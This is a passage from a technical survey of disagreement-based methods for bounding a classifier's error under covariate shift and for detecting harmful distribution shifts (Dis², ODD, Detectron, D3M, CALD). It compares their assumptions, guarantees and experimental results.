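This is 0.51 if the critic agrees confidently ($q = 0.99$) and 0.46 if it disagrees confidently ($q = 0.01$). Its minimum is 0.145, at $q = 0.476$. Photographs that make up 11% of the target and never occur in the source contribute 0.51 at $q = 0.99$ and almost nothing at $q = 0.01$. Confident agreement contributes about the same amount in both cases, although disagreement on the shared photographs adds only an eleventh as much to the discrepancy.

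At $q = 0.476$, the critic only just disagrees. In samples of 1,000 inputs from each distribution, the shared photographs would by chance be more common in the source sample nearly a quarter of the time, and the critic would then minimize its loss by agreeing. A linear critic also can't adjust its prediction for one kind of photograph without affecting others, so the conflict over the shared photographs can change its predictions for the rest.

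Mishra and Liu call the Dis² objective unstable in the overlap, because agreement and disagreement there can give the same discrepancy. They argue this from the form of the objective. They show no training curves and don't measure how much the critics vary between runs, so the instability is more an explanation than an observation. (Marchant and colleagues suggest that unsuitable losses may be behind it.)

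Their direct evidence comes from trained critics. They generated 4,000 two-dimensional datasets, each with a normally distributed source and target and a complicated boundary between two classes, and varied the distance between the two distributions. As the overlap grew, Dis² critics began to disagree with $h$ on the source, while ODD critics kept agreeing with it. On the target, Dis² critics still disagreed substantially even when the overlap was high.

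### Estimating the overlap and training the critic

Ideally, one would estimate the densities $p_S$ and $p_T$ and ignore target disagreement wherever both are high. Density estimation is difficult for inputs with many dimensions, so Mishra and Liu use a domain classifier, a model trained to tell source inputs from target inputs. It should have trouble where the two overlap. The procedure is:

1. Take equally many source and target inputs and train a small neural network to separate them, using the same features or logits that the critic reads.
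2. For each target input, record the network's probability $w(x)$ that the input came from the target.
3. Start the critic as a copy of $h$ and train it to minimise the weighted loss below.

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[\ell_{\text{agr}}(h(x), f(x))\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim T}\left[w(x)\,\ell_{\text{dis}}(h(x), f(x))\right]$$

The only change from Dis² is the weight $w(x)$. With balanced samples, a perfect domain classifier would give

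$$w(x) = \frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x) + p_T(x)} = \frac{1}{1 + r(x)},$$

where $r$ is the density ratio at $\alpha = 1$. An input that occurs only in the target has a weight of 1, and one that is equally common in both has a weight of 0.5.

The conflict therefore weakens but doesn't disappear. For the photographs above, $w = 0.11/0.21 = 0.52$, which moves the value of $q$ that minimizes the loss from 0.476 to 0.63. The critic now agrees with $h$, but the photographs still contribute at least 0.10 to the loss.

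With two classes and a critic whose predictions can be set independently for each input, minimising the weighted loss produces disagreement exactly where $w(x) > r(x)$. For Dis², $w$ is always 1, so the critic disagrees wherever an input is more common in the target than in the source, which also maximises the true discrepancy. With perfect ODD weights, the condition becomes $1/(1+r) > r$, or $r < 0.618$. The critic then disagrees only where an input is more than about 1.62 times as common in the target as in the source, so ODD's discrepancy is, by design, below the maximum.

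Mishra and Liu discount only the target loss because they want the critic to agree with $h$ throughout the overlap. If they discounted the source loss as well, these inputs would have almost no effect on training. When they tried this, the average gap between bound and true error rose only from 12.2 to 12.4 points. With perfect weights on both losses, the critic would again switch to disagreement at $r = 1$, so this result leaves some doubt about how much of ODD's improvement comes from resolving the conflict.

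### The bound and its assumptions

Let the overlap region contain every input whose density exceeds some threshold $\tau$ under both distributions. (Mishra and Liu call the threshold $\alpha$, but it has nothing to do with the target weight.) The discrepancy then splits into two parts,

$$\Delta(h,f) = \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,f) + \Delta_{\text{in}}(h,f),$$

which count disagreements outside and inside the region. Each part is still a share of all target inputs minus a share of all source inputs. The bound needs two assumptions:

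- Inside the region, the mistakes of $h$ make up no larger a share of the target than of the source: $\Delta_{\text{in}}(h,y^*) \le 0$.
- Outside the region, the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the truth: $\Delta_{\text{out}}(h,y^*) \le \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,f)$.

It follows that

$$\epsilon_T(h) = \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,y^*) + \Delta_{\text{in}}(h,y^*) \le \epsilon_S(h) + \Delta_{\text{out}}(h,f).$$

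With measured rates, and with $t$ for the sampling term of the Dis² bound, this becomes

$$\epsilon_T(h) \le \hat\epsilon_S(h) + \hat\Delta_{\text{out}}(h,f) + t,$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Mishra and Liu's printed proof applies the first assumption to the critic, although it concerns only the true labels. The derivation above avoids that step, and the sampling argument still works if the overlap region is chosen before anyone looks at the held-out data.

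Compared with Dis², the formula leaves out $\Delta_{\text{in}}(h,f)$, the critic's discrepancy inside the overlap. Leaving it out makes little difference for any given critic. In the two-dimensional experiments, the full discrepancy and the part outside the overlap differed by less than 0.01%. The bound is lower because ODD trains a different critic, with a smaller discrepancy. The first assumption is therefore important, because a smaller discrepancy is safe only if $h$ does no worse in the overlap.

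Covariate shift doesn't guarantee this. The correct labels stay the same, but inputs that $h$ gets wrong can become more common. Suppose $h$ misclassifies every photograph of some kind, and that kind makes up 10% of the source and 15% of the target, so that $h$'s error rises by 5 percentage points. Here $r = 0.67$ and $w = 0.6$, so weighted training favours agreement, and these photographs add nothing to the discrepancy. A Dis² critic could gain 0.05 by disagreeing on them.

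Meghrazi and Li (2026) created larger shifts of this kind in *Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift*. They resampled the test data for a classifier that identifies varieties of dry bean, so that the beans it was least sure about became more common. Every bean that could occur in one distribution could also occur in the other, but the classifier's error rose from 8.7% to 27.4% under a mild shift and to 40.6% under a stronger one. If $\tau$ were low enough to put every bean in the overlap region, the first assumption would be wrong by 19 and 32 percentage points.

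ODD's weights might still have caught much of this shift, because they depend on relative density. Beans that are five times as common in the target as in the source have a weight of 0.83, however common they are in the source. The training procedure is safer in such cases than the theorem's assumption, but the theorem doesn't describe the procedure exactly.

Mishra and Liu support the assumption with their two-dimensional datasets, in which the discrepancy between $h$ and the truth inside the overlap stayed close to zero. The shifts in these datasets moved the whole target distribution towards or away from the source, and weren't designed to make difficult inputs more common.

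### Tighter bounds and lower coverage

The main experiments used all the Dis² image benchmarks except Camelyon17, and the same five training methods. Gaps are in percentage points. All rows use $\delta = 0.01$ except those without the sampling term.

| Networks and critic | Dis² coverage | ODD coverage | Dis² average gap | ODD average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not domain-adversarial, features | 100% | 98.9% | 28.4 | 25.4 |
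| Not domain-adversarial, logits | 98.9% | 93.4% | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Not domain-adversarial, logits, no sampling term | 68.1% | 49.5% | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| Domain-adversarial, features | 100% | 93.3% | 18.9 | 16.6 |
| Domain-adversarial, logits | 75.0% | 73.3% | 8.8 | 7.4 |
| Domain-adversarial, logits, no sampling term | 28.3% | 20.0% | 9.4 | 10.1 |

For logits without domain-adversarial training, ODD narrowed the average gap by about a fifth. A paired test gave a p-value of about 2 in 10 million, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The improvement was largest where the network's target accuracy was high, which Mishra and Liu take as a sign of high overlap.

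Even a small drop in coverage matters for a bound meant to fail at most 1% of the time. The figures correspond to one failure in 91 for Dis² and six in 91 for ODD. Mishra and Liu write that both bounds held on 89 of 94 shifts, which doesn't match these figures. They acknowledge that ODD exceeds the permitted failure rate for a small range of $\delta$, and they suspect that it sometimes overestimates the overlap. The failures were mostly mild. When ODD's bound failed, it was on average 2.9 points below the true error.

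Still, ODD did better than making Dis² less cautious. Dropping the sampling term from Dis² narrowed the gap slightly more than ODD did but reduced coverage far more. Rosenfeld and Garg's validity score, on their slightly different set of shifts, gave either a wider gap than ODD or much lower coverage, depending on the threshold.

ODD is a worse choice than Dis² for domain-adversarial networks. On logits, the two bounds failed about as often, but when they failed, ODD's was too low by 7.4 points on average and Dis²'s by 5.0. On features, ODD failed on four of 60 shifts, while Dis² never failed. Mishra and Liu had expected some of this, because domain-adversarial training makes source and target features look alike. The domain classifier therefore estimates a high overlap even if the network has lost the information it needs to classify the target.

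They also ran one test on text, using CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. The target contained comments with the dataset's "black" identity label, and the source contained the others. The classifier's target error was about 35%. Dis² gave a bound of about 42% and ODD gave a bound of about 37%, so both were valid.

### When the domain classifier is wrong

A weight that is too low is much more dangerous than one that is too high. Suppose some photographs make up 2% of the source and 20% of the target, and $h$ misclassifies all of them, which raises its error by 18 points from source to target. The density ratio is 0.1 and the correct weight is 0.91, so training favours disagreement and the critic's discrepancy gains 0.18. If the domain classifier wrongly gave these photographs a weight of 0.05, training would favour agreement, and the bound would lose those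 18 points. Raising the weight to $w = 1$ would only give the same loss as Dis².

A domain classifier that separates source from target almost perfectly gives nearly every target input a weight close to 1. ODD then reduces to Dis², so it loses its advantage over Dis² but is no less valid. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that classifiers' density-ratio estimates are often severely inaccurate when two distributions are far apart, and that collecting more data is an inefficient remedy. These errors have little effect on ODD, because the weight is almost 1 whether an input is a thousand or a million times as common in the target as in the source.

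Methods that reweight source mistakes by $p_T/p_S$ are much more vulnerable. Meghrazi and Li used such weights to estimate a network's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs. For corruptions where a classifier could distinguish the corrupted photographs from clean ones almost perfectly, the true error averaged 77.0%, and estimates with weights based on the network's features were off by 52 points. For the other corruptions, the true error averaged 23.6% and the estimates were off by 8 points.

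Near-perfect separation is more likely when inputs have many dimensions. D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*, showed that requiring two groups to overlap limits how much they can differ, and that this limit tightens as the number of measured variables grows. This may be why ODD narrowed the gap by 22% on logits but only 11% on features, which have many more dimensions. Overfitting has a similar effect. ODD weights the same target inputs it used to train the domain classifier, so a classifier that memorised them would give them weights near 1 even if the distributions overlapped.

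The effect of miscalibration is harder to assess. Mishra and Liu tried seven sizes of domain classifier, from a linear model to a four-layer network. The classifiers' average calibration error, which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, ranged from 9% to 19%. The average gap between the bound and the true error barely changed, staying between 12.2 and 12.8 points. But Mishra and Liu don't report coverage for each classifier, so it's unclear from this test whether miscalibration makes the bound fail more often.

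Training the classifier on equal numbers of source and target inputs removes one cause of bias. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) states that density ratios from classifiers can be severely biased when the samples differ in size or the distributions overlap poorly.

Recalibrating the domain classifier might not help either. In Meghrazi and Li's experiment with difficult beans, recalibration made the weights more accurate on average but the error estimates worse. Under the milder shift, one common form of recalibration moved the estimate from 8.1 points too low to 12.1 points too low. The estimate depends on the share of the total weight given to misclassified beans, and that share can become less accurate even when the weights improve on average. Meghrazi and Li didn't test ODD, whose weights work differently, but its bound is similarly sensitive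 to the weights of target inputs that $h$ gets wrong, and nobody can identify those inputs without labels.

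## Detecting shifts that harm a deployed model

A hospital deciding whether to keep using a classifier may need only an alarm that goes off when the classifier becomes unreliable, rather than an estimate of its error. Such an alarm could work with much less data. With 5,000 labelled source inputs but only 10 target inputs, the sampling term of the Dis² bound is 0.39 at $\delta = 0.05$, so the bound gives little information about the error. Two methods, Detectron and D3M, use disagreement to raise alarms from target batches this small.

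### Why not flag every change in the inputs

The obvious alternative, a statistical test of whether the new inputs come from the source distribution, also reacts to changes that barely affect a model's accuracy. Ginsberg (2023) demonstrates this in *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*. Ginsberg trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, then blacked out a 5 × 5 pixel square in each corner of the test images. Accuracy was 98.48% on the original images and 98.09% on the altered ones, but a test that compared only the average brightness of 10 images from each set detected the change 98% of the time.

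The digits are in the middle of the images, so the network had probably learned to ignore the corners. A test that uses no information about the network can't account for this. More data makes the problem worse, because with enough of it a good test will detect any difference, however small.

### Defining harm through disagreement

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a definition that depends on the models as well as the inputs. Choose a limit $b$ on the source loss. A covariate shift from $S$ to $T$ is harmful if the learning algorithm can produce two or more models $f_1, \dots, f_k$ that all satisfy

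$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim S}\left[\ell(f_i(x), y^*(x))\right] \le b$$

and that disagree more often on the target:

$$\Pr_{x \sim T}\left[f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \text{ for some } i, j\right] > \Pr_{x \sim S}\left[f_i(x) \neq f_j(x) \text{ for some } i, j\right].$$

With only two models, the second condition is $\Delta(f_1, f_2) > 0$. If several models fit the source well but disagree on the target, the source data don't determine which of them is right there, and $h$ may be wrong. If every good digit classifier ignores the corners of the image, blacking them out causes no extra disagreement and the shift is harmless.

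Whether a shift is harmful in this sense depends on the hypothesis class. Ginsberg gives an example in which a quadratic curve separates the two classes, with one group of target inputs close to the source data and another farther away. If the hypothesis class contains only linear models, good models agree on both groups. Good quadratic models disagree on the distant group but not on the near one. With cubic or more complicated curves, good models can disagree on both groups, so even the small shift is harmful.

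The definition doesn't include the target error of $h$ or set a minimum size for the extra disagreement, so a shift can be "harmful" in this technical sense without doing any damage.

### How Detectron works

Detectron tests for harmful shift by trying to produce the disagreement. It requires $h$, its labelled training data, some held-out source inputs and a batch of $n$ unlabelled target inputs.

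1. Train a critic to predict the correct labels on the source training data and to disagree with $h$ on the $n$ target inputs.
2. Train more critics in the same way, but have each one try to disagree only on the target inputs where all earlier critics agreed with $h$.
3. Record the share of the $n$ inputs on which at least one critic disagrees with $h$.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 many times with $n$ held-out source inputs in place of the target inputs. The recorded shares form the null distribution, which shows how much disagreement to expect without a shift.
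5. Choose a false-alarm level $\delta$, such as 5%, and raise an alarm if the share from step 3 is above the $1-\delta$ quantile of the null distribution.

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Ginsberg used five critics per run and 100 calibration runs.

Unlike Dis², Detectron measures disagreement on the same inputs used to train its critics. This inflates the disagreement rate, but it does so equally in the calibration runs, so the comparison is still fair. If there is no shift, the target run behaves like another calibration run, and its rate is unlikely to be among the highest 5%.

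Ginsberg also considered measuring disagreement on fresh inputs, and proved a simple result for that case. Suppose there is no shift and a critic disagrees with $h$ at the same rate on $n$ fresh source inputs and $n$ fresh target inputs. By symmetry, the probability of more disagreements on the target is half the probability that the two counts differ. A tie is least likely when the rate is 50%, so this probability is at most

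$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{1}{4^n}\binom{2n}{n}\right),$$

which is 0.41 for $n = 10$. If the true probability is higher, there must be a shift. But this approach would mean splitting a batch of 10 target inputs into a part for training and a part for measurement, which leaves too few inputs for either.

The critics' training must also stop early. When Ginsberg trained critics on 100 images from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-10.1, the disagreement rates in the two cases differed most after about 50 training batches, and 10 batches were enough to tell the cases apart almost perfectly. After much longer training, the critics disagreed with $h$ on nearly every image in both cases, so the test became useless.

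### A very small weight on disagreement

The critics are meant to disagree with $h$ on the target only where this doesn't reduce their accuracy on the source. Ginsberg and colleagues use a counting argument to choose the weight on disagreement. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for each source example it gets right and $\lambda$ points for each target input on which it disagrees with $h$. Disagreeing on all $n$ target inputs in the batch earns $n\lambda$ points. If this is less than 1, it can't make up for even one more source error, so they set $\lambda = 1/(n+1)$.

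Here $\lambda$ multiplies a sum over inputs, whereas the target weight $\alpha$ multiplies an average. With $N$ source training examples, dividing the whole loss by $N$ turns both sums into averages and gives

$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda n}{N} = \frac{n}{(n+1)N} \approx \frac{1}{N}.$$

For 50,000 source images and 50 target images, $\alpha$ is about 0.00002, compared with 1 in Dis². A critic that maximised $\alpha\,\epsilon_T(h,f) - \epsilon_S(h,f)$ with this weight would disagree only on inputs more than about 50,000 times as common in the target as in the source, which in practice are inputs unlike anything in the training data.

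The argument is exact for counts but not for the losses that training minimises. Suppose there are two classes and the critic gives the prediction of $h$ a probability of 0.99 on all 50 target images. With the disagreement loss $-\log(1-q)$, these images add 50 × 4.61 / 51 = 4.5 to the total loss. Lowering a borderline source example's probability for the correct class from 0.51 to 0.49 adds only 0.04, though it makes the prediction wrong. The critic could make a hundred such mistakes and still reduce its loss by disagreeing on the target. Ginsberg advises checking the critics' accuracy on unseen source data during training, which would reveal this trade-off if it were large.

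### A worked example

Suppose someone monitors the leaf classifier with batches of 10 field photographs. They first make 100 calibration runs with held-out laboratory photographs, with these results:

| Disagreements out of 10 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration runs | 12 | 30 | 33 | 20 | 4 | 1 |

In 95 of the 100 runs, the critics disagreed with $h$ on at most 4 photographs. The threshold for a 5% false-alarm level is therefore 4, and 5 or more disagreements raise an alarm. Disagreement on 6 of the 10 field photographs would raise an alarm, but disagreement on 4 would not, although 4 is well above the calibration average of 2.8.

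Detection power is the share of target batches that raise an alarm. If 60 of 100 batches of field photographs gave 5 or more disagreements, the power would be 60%.

A second version of Detectron replaces the count with entropy, a measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the classes. For each input, it averages the probabilities from $h$ and the critics and computes $-\sum_c \bar p_c \log \bar p_c$, where $\bar p_c$ is the average probability of class $c$. With one critic and two classes, if $h$ and the critic both give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33. If the critic gives 0.2 and 0.8, the entropy rises to 0.69. The test then compares the entropies on the target batch with those from the calibration runs. It can detect a critic that has moved towards disagreement without changing its predicted class.

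### Detection power with 10, 20 and 50 inputs

Ginsberg and colleagues tested Detectron on three shifts:

- **Heart disease.** The classifier predicts heart disease from nine measurements per patient. The source patients came from Cleveland and Hungary, and the target patients from Switzerland and Long Beach.
- **CIFAR-10.1.** The target contains newly collected photographs that closely resemble the original CIFAR-10 images.
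- **Camelyon17.** The classifier looks for cancer in tissue images. The source images came from three hospitals and the target images from another.

The table gives detection power as a percentage for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs, at a false-alarm level of 5%. The Detectron row shows results for the version that counts disagreements.

| Method | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
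| Shift in predicted classes (BBSD) | 13 / 22 / 46 | 7 / 5 / 12 | 16 / 38 / 87 |
| Distance from source classes (relative Mahalanobis) | 11 / 36 / 66 | 5 / 3 / 4 | 16 / 40 / 89 |
| Entropy of independently trained networks | 13 / 32 / 64 | 33 / 52 / 68 | 14 / 26 / 82 |
| Domain classifier | 15 / 51 / 98 | 3 / 4 / 4 | 11 / 59 / 59 |
| Learned similarity between inputs (MMD-D) | 9 / 12 / 27 | 24 / 10 / 5 | 42 / 62 / 69 |
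| Fit of density models (H-Div) | 15 / 26 / 37 | 2 / 5 / 4 | 3 / 7 / 23 |
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |

Detectron had the highest power in eight of the nine cases. Its advantage was largest on Camelyon17, where it almost always detected the shift from 10 images and no other method's power exceeded 42%. On CIFAR-10.1 with 10 or 20 images, its lead over independently trained networks was within the margin of error, which was about 5 points for each figure. A domain classifier did better on the heart data with 50 patients, but according to Ginsberg, the entropy version of Detectron beat every baseline on those data at all three sample sizes.

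The domain classifier detected the CIFAR-10.1 shift no more often than chance, because the two sets of photographs are too similar for it to tell apart with so few examples. Critics trained to disagree with $h$, however, disagreed with it more often on the new photographs than on the original ones.

Classifiers trained on the heart, CIFAR-10 and Camelyon17 data all lose accuracy under these shifts. On the heart data, for example, a simple neural network's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.42, where 0.5 is random guessing. The results therefore show that Detectron can detect harmful shifts, but not that it ignores harmless ones such as the blacked-out corners. Marchant and colleagues later repeated the heart experiment with five classes and a different loss, but again measured only how well the test detected the shift.

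### What an alarm means

Detectron's null hypothesis is that it is no easier to train critics to disagree with $h$ on the target than on the source. An alarm is evidence against that hypothesis, but it doesn't show that $h$ has become less accurate, because $h$ may be correct wherever the critics disagree with it.

In the earlier example of circles and squares, a linear critic can agree with $h$ on the whole source while disagreeing on one of the two target clusters. With enough inputs, Detectron would raise an alarm even if $h$ classified every target input correctly.

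The absence of an alarm doesn't prove that the model is safe either. In the example of interleaved source and target points, Detectron with threshold critics would usually raise no alarm even under the labelling that makes $h$ wrong on every target input. More generally, no method that uses only the inputs can detect a change in the correct labels if the inputs stay the same.

The strength of the evidence is also a poor measure of the size of the problem. In the worked example, 6 disagreements out of 10 don't imply a 60% error rate, since the critics disagreed with $h$ on 28% of photographs even without a shift. With very large batches, a tiny increase in disagreement could trigger an alarm.

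An alarm doesn't identify the cause of a shift. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* distinguishes changes in the population from faults in the system that prepares the data, and notes that either can produce the same shift. A hospital might need to retrain its model in the first case but repair its data feed in the second. The sensible response to an alarm is therefore to investigate, preferably by labelling some of the new inputs.

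### D3M: sampling disagreement instead of training for it

Detectron has to train new critics for every batch, which requires the original training data. Nguyen and colleagues designed D3M (Disagreement-Driven Deterioration Monitoring) to avoid both by doing all its preparation before deployment.

The reference model has a variational Bayesian last layer. For each input, this layer computes a normal distribution over logits, with a mean and a variance for each class, instead of the single set of logits that an ordinary last layer computes. $h$ predicts the class with the highest average softmax probability over that distribution. Training rewards high probability for the correct labels and penalises distributions that are far from a standard normal.

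Calibration starts with a random batch of $n$ held-out source inputs. For each input, the method draws logits from that input's distribution, applies softmax, and samples a class from the resulting probabilities. It then records how often the sampled classes differ from the predictions of $h$. It does this 5,000 times for the batch and keeps the highest disagreement rate. The method repeats this process for a total of 1,000 random batches and stores the 1,000 maxima.

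During deployment, the method computes the same maximum for a batch of $n$ new inputs and raises an alarm if that maximum reaches the $1-\delta$ quantile of the stored values.

The 5,000 draws take the place of trained critics. Suppose $h$ has a confidence of 0.9 on each of 10 inputs. A typical draw disagrees with $h$ on one input, but the highest number of disagreements in any of the 5,000 draws is usually 5 or 6. If $h$'s confidence falls to 0.7, the highest number is usually 8 or 9.

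Nguyen and colleagues describe the draws as samples of alternative models that fit the source data. In their procedure, however, the draws for different inputs are independent, so they don't come from one alternative model applied to the whole batch. Averaged over the draws, the probability of each class is simply the probability that $h$ gives it. With the standard softmax, the chance of disagreement on an input is therefore exactly one minus the confidence of $h$. (They used the standard softmax on every dataset except Camelyon17, where they flattened the probabilities to get more varied draws.)

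In effect, D3M tests whether $h$ has become less confident. This can be a useful warning, but it is a much weaker test than searching for good models that disagree. If the leaf classifier is confidently wrong about field photographs because it relies on the background, D3M will miss the failure. Detectron might find a critic that uses the leaf instead.

### What D3M guarantees

The guarantees are for an idealised version of D3M with two classes and covariate shift. Let $\mathcal{G}$ contain every model in the hypothesis class whose source error is no higher than that of $h$. The idealised version searches $\mathcal{G}$ for the model that disagrees most with $h$. Write $M_S$ and $M_T$ for the largest disagreement rates it can find on the source and on the target. Nguyen and colleagues call a shift deteriorating if some $f$ in $\mathcal{G}$ has $\Delta(h,f) > 0$. There are three cases:

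- If the shift isn't deteriorating, $M_T$ is at most $M_S$. The false-alarm rate is then at most $\delta$ plus a term that shrinks exponentially as the number of source examples grows.
- If the shift is deteriorating and $M_T > M_S$, the method detects it with high probability, given enough data. The required number of target inputs is proportional to $1/(\xi - 2\epsilon_S(h))^2$, where $\xi$ is the largest discrepancy between $h$ and any model in $\mathcal{G}$.
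- If the shift is deteriorating but $M_T \le M_S$, the detection rate stays around $\delta$, however many inputs arrive.

The last case is a weakness. Suppose $h$ has 5% source error and $\mathcal{G}$ contains two other models. One disagrees with $h$ on 2% of the source and 9% of the target. The other disagrees with $h$ on 10% of the source and 4% of the target. The first model's discrepancy is 0.07, so the shift is deteriorating. But the largest disagreement rate falls from 10% to 9%, which gives no reason for an alarm. This is less likely when $h$ is more accurate, because the triangle inequality limits $M_S$ to twice the source error of $h$.

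All three results are about disagreement, and their link to error holds in only one direction. If the true labelling $y^*$ belongs to the hypothesis class, any rise in the error of $h$ makes the shift deteriorating, because $y^*$ has a positive discrepancy with $h$. Nguyen and colleagues also state that, conversely, a deteriorating shift must raise the error if the discrepancy is at least $2(\kappa + \epsilon)$, where $\kappa$ is an upper bound on the total variation between $S$ and $T$ and $\epsilon$ is a small source error. No shift can meet this condition, because the discrepancy between two models never exceeds the total variation.

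A shift can therefore count as deteriorating under their definition even if $h$ stays just as accurate. The limit on false alarms doesn't apply to such a shift, so the theory doesn't show that D3M ignores every harmless change. The theory also doesn't cover the version people would use, which replaces the search over $\mathcal{G}$ with random draws.

### What the D3M experiments found

Nguyen and colleagues used the same three datasets as the Detectron experiments. The table gives detection power in per cent for batches of 10, 20 and 50 inputs. The last row is the standard deviation across 10 separately trained D3M models.

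| | Heart disease | CIFAR-10.1 | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detectron | 24 / 57 / 82 | 37 / 54 / 83 | 97 / 100 / 96 |
| D3M | 38 / 25 / 69 | 40 / 45 / 74 | 89 / 93 / 99 |
| Spread of D3M | 19 / 28 / 33 | 10 / 10 / 12 | 20 / 5 / 2 |

D3M did slightly worse overall and was much less consistent, especially on the heart data. With 200 inputs, its power was at least 99% on all three datasets.

The comparison is also biased in D3M's favour. D3M ran at a false-alarm level of 10%, while the Detectron figures come from Ginsberg and colleagues, who used 5%. Nguyen and colleagues left out D3M models whose false-alarm rate on source data exceeded 10%, and trained replacements until they had 10 that passed. A hospital could do the same check before deployment. But Nguyen and colleagues also chose D3M's settings partly for high detection power, and a hospital could do that only if it had examples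 of the harmful shift in advance.

Nguyen and colleagues' most useful evidence comes from hospital records, because it includes a shift that did little harm. They used GEMINI, a dataset of more than 200,000 patients from seven hospitals, to predict death within 14 days. They trained a model on older records and tested it on each half-year from 2018 to 2021. The model's performance hardly changed, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, while several tests that compare the input distributions raised many.

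They then trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and tested it on batches with a growing share of patients over 85. As the share grew, the model's performance fell and D3M raised alarms more often, about as reliably as the best of the other methods. Each batch had 200 patients, so the results don't show how well D3M would separate harmful from harmless changes in batches of only 10 or 20.

### Cost, training data and repeated checks

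Detectron requires a lot of computation. With five critics per run, 100 calibration runs involve 500 short training jobs. Later batches of the same size can reuse the calibration runs, but each new batch requires another five training jobs. D3M moves much of the computation to the period before deployment. After that, it only has to pass each batch through the network once and sample from the last layer. Its training and calibration took less than an hour on every dataset, but Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it is sensitive to its settings, and finding good ones takes additional time.

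Detectron also needs the labelled training data for as long as it runs. A hospital may not be allowed to keep patient records for this purpose, and a small device may not have room for them. D3M needs only the model and the stored disagreement rates. But Detectron can monitor a classifier that is already in use, while D3M requires one with the special last layer.

Neither method accounts for repeated checks, since the false-alarm level applies to a single batch. If a hospital tests one batch a day at a level of 5%, and the tests are roughly independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 days is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. At a level of 10%, the chance is 88%.

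One remedy is to divide the permitted false-alarm rate among the checks. A total of 5% over 20 days allows 0.25% each day. D3M's 1,000 stored values are enough to set such a threshold roughly, but 100 Detectron runs aren't, because the highest of 100 values estimates the cutoff for only about the top 1%. A stricter threshold also makes real failures harder to detect.

Sequential tests are designed for data that arrive over time. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) treats the data as a stream whose distribution may keep changing. Its method is meant to limit false alarms and raise correct ones quickly. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes two earlier sequential approaches. Amoukou and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate the errors of the first,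 and monitor those estimates. Prinster and colleagues (2025) use a test that adapts to mild covariate shifts and raises an alarm for more serious ones.

### Monitoring foundation models for tables

D3M needs a special last layer, so it cannot be used with models that learn a task from examples in their input, without any change to their weights. TabPFN and TabICL are foundation models for tables that work this way, predicting the labels of new rows after reading a set of labelled ones. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for these models called CALD.

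CALD returns to training for disagreement but measures a different quantity, the cross-entropy on a fixed set of labeled source rows called the anchor set. It briefly trains the model's final part to predict the correct labels for these rows while disagreeing with the model's original predictions on a new batch, then records the anchor loss. If the new batch resembles the source, the two goals conflict and the anchor loss stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can disagree on it without getting worse on the anchor set. CALD therefore raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

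The threshold again comes from repeated runs on source data. With $m$ calibration runs, the false-alarm rate for one batch is at most $\delta + 1/(m+1)$ if all settings are fixed in advance. The main experiments didn't meet this condition, because Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues chose the learning rate using data they knew had shifted.

Those experiments covered 14 datasets and included harmless shifts as well as harmful ones, which the original Detectron benchmarks did not. On harmful shifts, CALD did as well as or better than 15 other methods. On harmless shifts, it had the best balance between detecting failures and avoiding false alarms.

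The theory is weaker than these results. It shows that the anchor loss should fall under a sufficiently severe shift, but the required condition failed on all ten datasets where Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues checked it. They also measured the conflict between the two training goals directly and found less of it on shifted batches in nine of the ten datasets. The conflict eased least, or not at all, on the two datasets where the anchor loss barely distinguished shifted batches from source batches.

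## Loss functions that reward disagreement

Dis², ODD and Detectron train their critics by minimising an agreement loss on source inputs plus a weighted disagreement loss on target inputs. All three use cross-entropy for agreement, but researchers have used at least four losses for disagreement. In the formulas below, $y = h(x)$ is the reference model's predicted class, and $s = f(x)$ is the critic's logit vector.

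### Why disagreement has no standard loss

To agree with $h$, the critic has to predict the same class $y$ that $h$ predicts. Cross-entropy is close to zero only when the critic gives $y$ a probability near 1. If the critic predicts another class, the probability it gives $y$ is at most 1/2, so cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$.

With two classes, training the critic to disagree is as simple as training it to agree, because one can flip the label and use cross-entropy again. With more classes, using one of the $K-1$ alternatives as the target would penalise the critic for predicting any of the others, even though those predictions also disagree.

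Another difficulty is that the set of logits that disagree with $h$ need not be convex. Suppose $h$ predicts "healthy" for a leaf, and the critic's logits are for "healthy", "early blight" and "late blight", in that order. Logits of (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) both disagree with $h$, but their midpoint, (3, 2, 2), agrees.

This matters because people prefer convex losses, whose value halfway between two points is never above the average of the values at those points. If the critic is linear and both losses are convex in the logits, gradient descent can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. But a convex disagreement loss can't be lower at both disagreeing vectors than at their midpoint, (3, 2, 2), so with three or more classes, no convex loss can always rank disagreement as better than agreement.

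### Negated cross-entropy

The simplest idea is to put a minus sign in front of the agreement loss. Write $p_c = \sigma(s)_c$ for the critic's probability of class $c$, and $q = p_y$ for its probability of the reference model's class. The loss and its gradient are

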